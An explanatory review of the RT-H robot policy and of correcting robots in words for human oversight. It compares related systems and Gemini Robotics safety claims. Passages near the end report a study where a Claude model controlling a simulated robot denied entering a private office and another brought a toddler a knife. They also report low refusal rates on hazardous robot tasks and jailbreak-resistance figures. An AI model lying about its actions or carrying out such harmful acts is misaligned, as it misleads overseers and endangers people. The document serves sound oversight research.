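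Entirely new tasks were too hard for RT-H alone. Using the model trained on both sets, the team showed four examples in which a person helped: pouring from a paper cup into a bowl, wiping a table with a sponge, unstacking cups, and putting an apple into the pistachio jar. RT-H picked up the cups without help and needed corrections only to unstack them. With the apple, it needed none until the apple was close to the jar. The examples are consistent with a reach learned in one task carrying over to another. But the team gave no success rates for them and showed no attempts by RT-2, so the examples can't show that RT-H needs less data than a flat model to learn a new task.

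### Learning from corrections

RT-H did far better when a person could replace its phrases during the eight original tasks. Belkhale and colleagues describe the success rates as near perfect, even on the tasks that need the most precision. Because the action query still produced every movement, the team infers that the choice of phrase often limits RT-H's performance. The results with human corrections are better evidence on this point than the errors on recorded data, although the person also judged timing and could try another phrase when one didn't work.

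The next experiment tested whether the model could learn from such help and then work alone. For each of the eight tasks, the team collected 30 successful episodes in which a person corrected RT-H in words, and trained RT-H's phrase prediction on them. For comparison, they collected 30 successful episodes per task in which a person took over from RT-2 with virtual-reality teleoperation, and trained RT-2 on those using IWR, a method from Mandlekar and colleagues. They also trained a version of RT-H on both the corrected phrases and the actions that followed them.

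The counts and intervals in this table follow from the published percentages, assuming 80 trials per model:

| Model | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 20 | 25% | 17–35% |
| RT-2 after teleoperated corrections | 10 | 13% | 7–22% |
| RT-H | 32 | 40% | 30–51% |
| RT-H after corrections in words | 50 | 63% | 52–72% |
| RT-H after training on phrases and actions | 39 | 49% | 38–60% |

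The advertised result is that RT-H beats RT-2 with IWR by 50 points after corrections, 63% against 13%. But RT-H was already 15 points ahead before any corrections. It is fairer to compare how much each policy changed, as Belkhale and colleagues also recommend. RT-H gained 23 points, while RT-2 lost 12.

RT-H's gain has the strongest statistical support of the robot results. By the same test as before, chance would produce a change that large less than 1% of the time. Much of the gain may come from the two jar tasks, where the team reports an improvement of "60-70%". The team doesn't make clear whether that improvement is over RT-H's earlier score or over the corrected RT-2. If it is over RT-H's earlier score, the jar tasks account for 12 to 14 of the 18 additional successes.

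RT-2's drop in performance is harder to interpret. IWR had worked well in its inventors' experiments, so this may not have been a fair test of it. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that 30 episodes per task and a single round of correction were too little for IWR, and that the teleoperated movements may have differed too much from the training data. The team also gave the teleoperated corrections the same light weighting as RT-H's corrections, instead of the much heavier weighting that IWR normally uses. Since RT-2 failed more often to begin with, its 30 episodes per task probably also had to cover a wider range of mistakes.

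The comparison also changes two things at once, the model and the way people correct it. To separate them, the team could have corrected RT-H by teleoperation too. They could also have given RT-H 30 extra ordinary demonstrations per task, to see how much of the 23 points came from more data on the test tasks. The experiment is good evidence that RT-H learns from a modest number of corrections in words, but weaker evidence that correcting a robot in words works better than correcting it by teleoperation.

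Training on the actions as well as the phrases raised RT-H's score by only 9 points. The team attributes the small gain to the model's tendency to copy its own clumsy movements, as it did with the jar lid. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the 14-point difference between the two versions of RT-H is again about as large as chance could produce.

Performance on one task, placing the oatmeal packet in the bowl, got worse after training on corrected phrases. The robot often grasped the packet and then got stuck, predicting "close gripper" over and over. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that this phrase was slightly too common among the corrections for the task.

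RT-H occasionally got into the same loop without any correction training, probably because the camera image barely changes once the gripper has closed. The model predicts the same phrase again and the arm stays where it is, so the next image is nearly the same too. The team notes that a flat model might not fail this way, since it has no phrase to repeat. But anyone reading RT-H's predicted phrases can see what has gone wrong. The team expects that a follow-up correction, "move arm up", or further rounds of correction would fix the oatmeal task, but didn't report trying either.

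## What correction in words offers human oversight of robots

RT-H gives a supervisor more ability than a flat model does to see what the robot is about to do, change its movement at once, and make that change last into later runs. Its main weakness for oversight is that its phrases describe only how the arm moves, a fraction of a second at a time, and much of what worries a supervisor doesn't appear in them.

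### Seeing what the robot is about to do

RT-H can display a phrase such as "rotate arm right" before the arm turns, whereas RT-2 gives a supervisor only a row of bin numbers to read. The phrase is an input to RT-H's action, so a person can change the arm's movement by changing the phrase. A separate program could caption any robot's behaviour, but its captions could be wrong without affecting the movement.

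This also helps a developer locate faults. When RT-H got stuck repeating "close gripper", the phrase was wrong. If the arm overshoots a bowl after an operator enters "move arm left", the phrase is right but the movement is wrong. A developer can tell these cases apart with just a log of phrases and the video. Belkhale and colleagues suggest fixing wrong phrases by adjusting the labelling program or collecting corrections. Fixing a poor movement probably requires more demonstrations.

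The phrase gives the operator little warning, however. RT-H predicts it only one step ahead, which at RT-2's speed means a second at most. Few people could read it, compare it with the scene and press a key in that time. The phrase often stays the same for several steps, but the operator most needs to read it when it changes. The operator will therefore usually interrupt a bad movement only after it has begun. Approving movements in advance would mean pausing the robot at every change of phrase, which would make it much slower.

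The phrase also doesn't reveal the motion's purpose. "Move arm forward" could describe a robot handing someone a spoon or handing a toddler a knife. To tell the difference, the supervisor has to look at the gripper and know the task, as with any robot. RT-H doesn't write out its later steps either, so a supervisor can't spot a bad plan before the arm starts to carry it out.

Even a correct phrase can leave out the part of the movement that matters, because RT-H's action query also uses the task and the image. This lets RT-H adapt a phrase to the scene, but the arm can also depart from the phrase, and a supervisor would need to know how often that happens.

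As a simple check, a developer could run the labelling program on the robot's movements and raise an alarm when the resulting label contradicts the phrase on the screen. This would catch an arm that goes right after "move arm left", but not one that goes left as announced and knocks over a glass.

### Changing the movement at once

RT-H did best with live correction, nearly always succeeding when a person replaced the phrases it predicted. The operator used a keyboard and only had to recognise a problem, such as the arm being too low. Many more people can do this than can steer a robot hand in six directions at once.

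That seems likely, but Belkhale and colleagues report no study with untrained users, so nobody knows how fast a newcomer would learn which phrases work. The team's human labellers sometimes got directions wrong, and some newcomers might similarly confuse the robot's left with their own.

The team also doesn't report how many corrections a run needed. A run with one correction and a run with thirty both count as successes, though the second takes far more of the operator's effort. RT-H completed 40% of its runs alone, so roughly six in ten would need help. Because the operator can't know in advance which ones, someone has to watch every run from start to finish. Correcting the robot in words lowers the skill needed to supervise it, but it isn't clear that it saves any time.

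The operator also depends on the action model to carry out corrections accurately. When the arm overshoots the bowl, the operator can enter "move arm right", but the arm may then overshoot the other way. Someone teleoperating the robot would stop their hand at the right place. The problem is more likely on unfamiliar tasks, where a robot most needs a supervisor, so teleoperation would still be worth having as a fallback.

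All of these experiments measured whether the robot finished its task, and none tested whether a person could prevent harm. Guiding a robot to take the lid off a jar with a few phrases is some evidence of control, but in that task a correction can come a second late without causing harm. A correction in words also has to pass through the model that is making the mistake and, if that model runs on a remote server as the largest RT-2 did, through a network connection. An emergency stop has to work even when the model or the connection has failed, so corrections in words can't replace it.

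### Making a correction last

RT-H can repeat a corrected mistake in the next run until someone retrains the model. Retraining on 30 corrected episodes per task raised its success rate from 40% to 63%, but made the robot worse at placing the oatmeal packet. A supervisor who fixes one behaviour this way should therefore test the others again.

For training, the team kept only corrections from successful episodes. That makes sense for teaching a robot to open jars, but it would work badly for teaching caution. Suppose a child reaches for the jar, and the operator tells the arm to back away and abandons the task. The episode counts as a failure, so an important safety correction is left out of the training data. A developer who wanted RT-H to learn from such cases would have to keep them and judge them by something other than task success.

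The model also learns the correction but not the reason for it. A person might say "move arm up" because the arm is too low for the lid or because somebody's hand is in the way, and the training example has the same phrase either way. With enough examples the model might learn from the images to avoid hands, but 30 episodes of jar-opening are unlikely to be enough.

### Corrections about goals as well as movements

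Other groups let people correct a robot at the level of subtasks, which leaves more room for people to give reasons. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), led by Lucy Xiaoyang Shi, used one policy to choose short spoken-style instructions and another to carry them out. A person watching could override an instruction aloud, and the team then trained the first policy on those corrections, without further teleoperation. This resembles RT-H's scheme but mostly handled larger units of behaviour, though it also allowed small adjustments such as moving a bit to the left. *Hi Robot* (2025), also led by Shi, used a vision-language model to interpret looser remarks. If someone says "that's not trash" while the robot clears a table, the model chooses what the robot should do instead. RT-H can't use such a remark directly, because its operator would first have to translate it into arm movements.

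*STEER* (2025), by Laura Smith and colleagues, works at a level closer to RT-H's. It trains a policy on detailed descriptions of how the robot carries out each part of a task, so that a person or a vision-language model can combine those parts in new ways.

Subtasks can be too coarse, though. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the robot was supposed to put a hammer on a towel but kept going for a mushroom. If a supervisor can only give subtasks, such as "drop the mushroom" and then "reach for the hammer", the robot may repeat the mistake because it has confused the two objects. Their policy also accepts motion phrases, so the supervisor can tell the robot to move right and up, which gets it away from the mushroom.

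Their policy takes six kinds of command:

| Kind of command | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "move left" |
| Path | move the gripper between marked points in the image |
| Point | grasp the object at a marked point |
| Combination | move left from a marked point to the carrot |

To use the last three, the operator interrupts the robot, types a command with placeholders and clicks on the camera image to fill them in. Motion commands worked well for spatial relations, and marked points for unfamiliar objects. Task and subtask commands were never the best in any category, but they were dependable for familiar parts of a job, such as reaching for a known object. The best kind of command depends on what has gone wrong, and RT-H offers only one kind.

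The near-perfect scores with a person in charge are an upper bound, because Chen and colleagues used the person as an "oracle" to find out how well the policy could do with ideal commands. We can infer little from them about an ordinary supervisor. The person had to wait two seconds between commands, partly to prevent teleoperation by rapid typing. At RT-2's speed, two seconds is only two to six steps, so a person could still intervene quite often.

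They then replaced the human supervisor with Gemini 3.0, a general-purpose Google model, which received the earlier images and commands and chose a new command every 20 steps. When a pointing command sent the robot towards the wrong banana, the model switched to motion phrases to guide it to the right-hand side. On long tasks, this worked better than limiting the same model to giving subtasks. It could relieve people of much of the watching that RT-H requires. A person would then supervise the model, mainly by reading the reasons it writes for its commands.

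### Written reasoning in Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind kept the idea of written motions in its later models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) cites RT-H as a precedent for "thinking traces", which are text that the model writes before it acts. In the full system, a reasoning model takes a broad request, such as packing a suitcase for London, checks the weather forecast, and sends instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" to a vision-language-action model. This second model divides each instruction into pieces lasting a few seconds, and it can write out motions like "move the gripper to the left" before producing the actions.

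The traces show a supervisor the purpose of a movement as well as the movement itself. In one run, a humanoid robot packs objects into a white bag. Each trace has a "next step", such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, followed by a "motion description". When a water bottle slips from the robot's right hand and lands near its left, the next trace is about picking it up with the left hand, so anyone reading it knows why the left arm has started to move.

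The humanoid's motion descriptions look much harder to use than RT-H's phrases. RT-H controls one arm, so a few words are enough. The humanoid has two arms, two hands, two wrists, a head and a body that turns, and a single description can mention most of them. The descriptions often put "slightly" before a direction, which gives an idea of distance that RT-H's phrases lack. But no one could follow a description that long as the robot moves, let alone correct it. The "next step" is probably more useful for a person to read and change.

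According to the report, the traces make the robot more interpretable and so improve trust and safety. The evidence is qualitative, consisting of examples like the water bottle. The team also measured task progress with and without thinking and found a clear gain on multi-step tasks, but this is evidence of better performance rather than safety. A safety test would measure whether people who read the traces catch more dangerous movements, or catch them sooner, than people who only watch the robot.

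The report's breakdown of failures suggests how much such readers could catch. With the reasoning model as the planner, the failure rate on long tasks was 22%. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, errors in judging when a step was finished for 4, and failures to carry out a step for 9. A person who checked only the written plans could have prevented at most 9 of the 22 points, or about 40% of the failures. When the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the planner, the failure rate was 44.5%, and bad plans made up 25.5 points of it, so reading the plans would have been more worthwhile. As planners improve, a larger share of failures may come from the movement, where reading the text helps less.

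### Whether robots do what they write

Written reasoning is useful for oversight only if the robot acts on it. In *Do What You Say* (2025), Yilin Wu and colleagues found that when a model writes a plan before moving, its movements can miss the intended outcome even if the plan is correct, especially in situations unlike the training data. Their method has the model propose several action sequences, simulates the outcome of each, and picks the one that best fits the plan. Like the check with RT-H's labelling program, this tests movement against text, but it compares outcomes instead of directions. It depends on a simulation good enough to predict those outcomes.

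A robot's account of what it has already done may be unreliable too. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only read about the situations. When they controlled a simulated robot in them, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't apply to normal use. The models are also general-purpose, unlike RT-H, which doesn't report afterwards on what it did. Still, the denials are a good reason to check a robot's statements against its sensor records.

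An advantage of RT-H is that a person can replace its phrase and watch whether the arm follows. In the published examples it does, even for motions that are rare in the task. The same test would work on a robot's thinking traces. If a developer changes "left hand" to "right hand" in the text and the robot still reaches with its left, the text wasn't controlling the movement. Passing the test on familiar tasks wouldn't prove that the text controls movement in unfamiliar ones, but it would be better evidence than traces that merely look sensible.

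Some newer systems give a supervisor no text to test. Chen and colleagues compare their policy with two earlier methods that learn from written reasoning in training but don't write any while the robot is working, which saves time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which documents a model small enough to run on the robot itself, lists numerical actions as the only output. It presents this as reducing risk, since the model can't write harmful text, but the supervisor then has no text to test, as with RT-2.

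### What Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 rely on for safety

Google DeepMind released the larger Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and version 2.5 in November. According to the company's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, the July model can explain its approach while it acts, and users can redirect it in everyday language. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes robots that think before they interact with the world. Neither page mentions motion phrases, so it is unclear whether these models still write them or would let a person edit them.

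Much of the safety work has moved to the reasoning model, which monitors the scene and uses the action model as a tool. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new test of whether the model refuses unsafe uses of its tools, identifies impossible tasks, and requests human help when it is uncertain.

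With RT-H, the person decides when to step in. If the robot instead decided when to ask for help, one person could look after several robots without watching each of them all the time, but a robot might not ask when it is confidently wrong. Hansen and Xu report that the reasoning model sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was 91.3% accurate in finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A hand moving at 20 cm per second travels 19 cm in that time. These tests measure how well the model tracks task progress, but a supervisor would also want to know how fast the robot stops for a person.

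Refusing dangerous instructions is another safeguard, but AI models have so far done it unevenly. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and received five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If the trials were evenly divided, each model attempted each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time. The other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

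Google has reported a much better figure for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, as 99.5%. The two tests cover different models and different requests, so their results can't be used to rank the models. Neither test shows how a model would handle commands at RT-H's level. A model can refuse a request to stab someone, but it has much less reason to refuse an instruction to move the arm forward, and a person could combine such instructions into a harmful act.

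For the on-device version, Google DeepMind recommends supplementing the model with low-level controllers that plan collision-free motion and limit force, and with safety mechanisms built into the hardware. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers version 1.5, it compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. It also warns that the feature that stops the robot when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and says operators are responsible for using the models and equipment safely.
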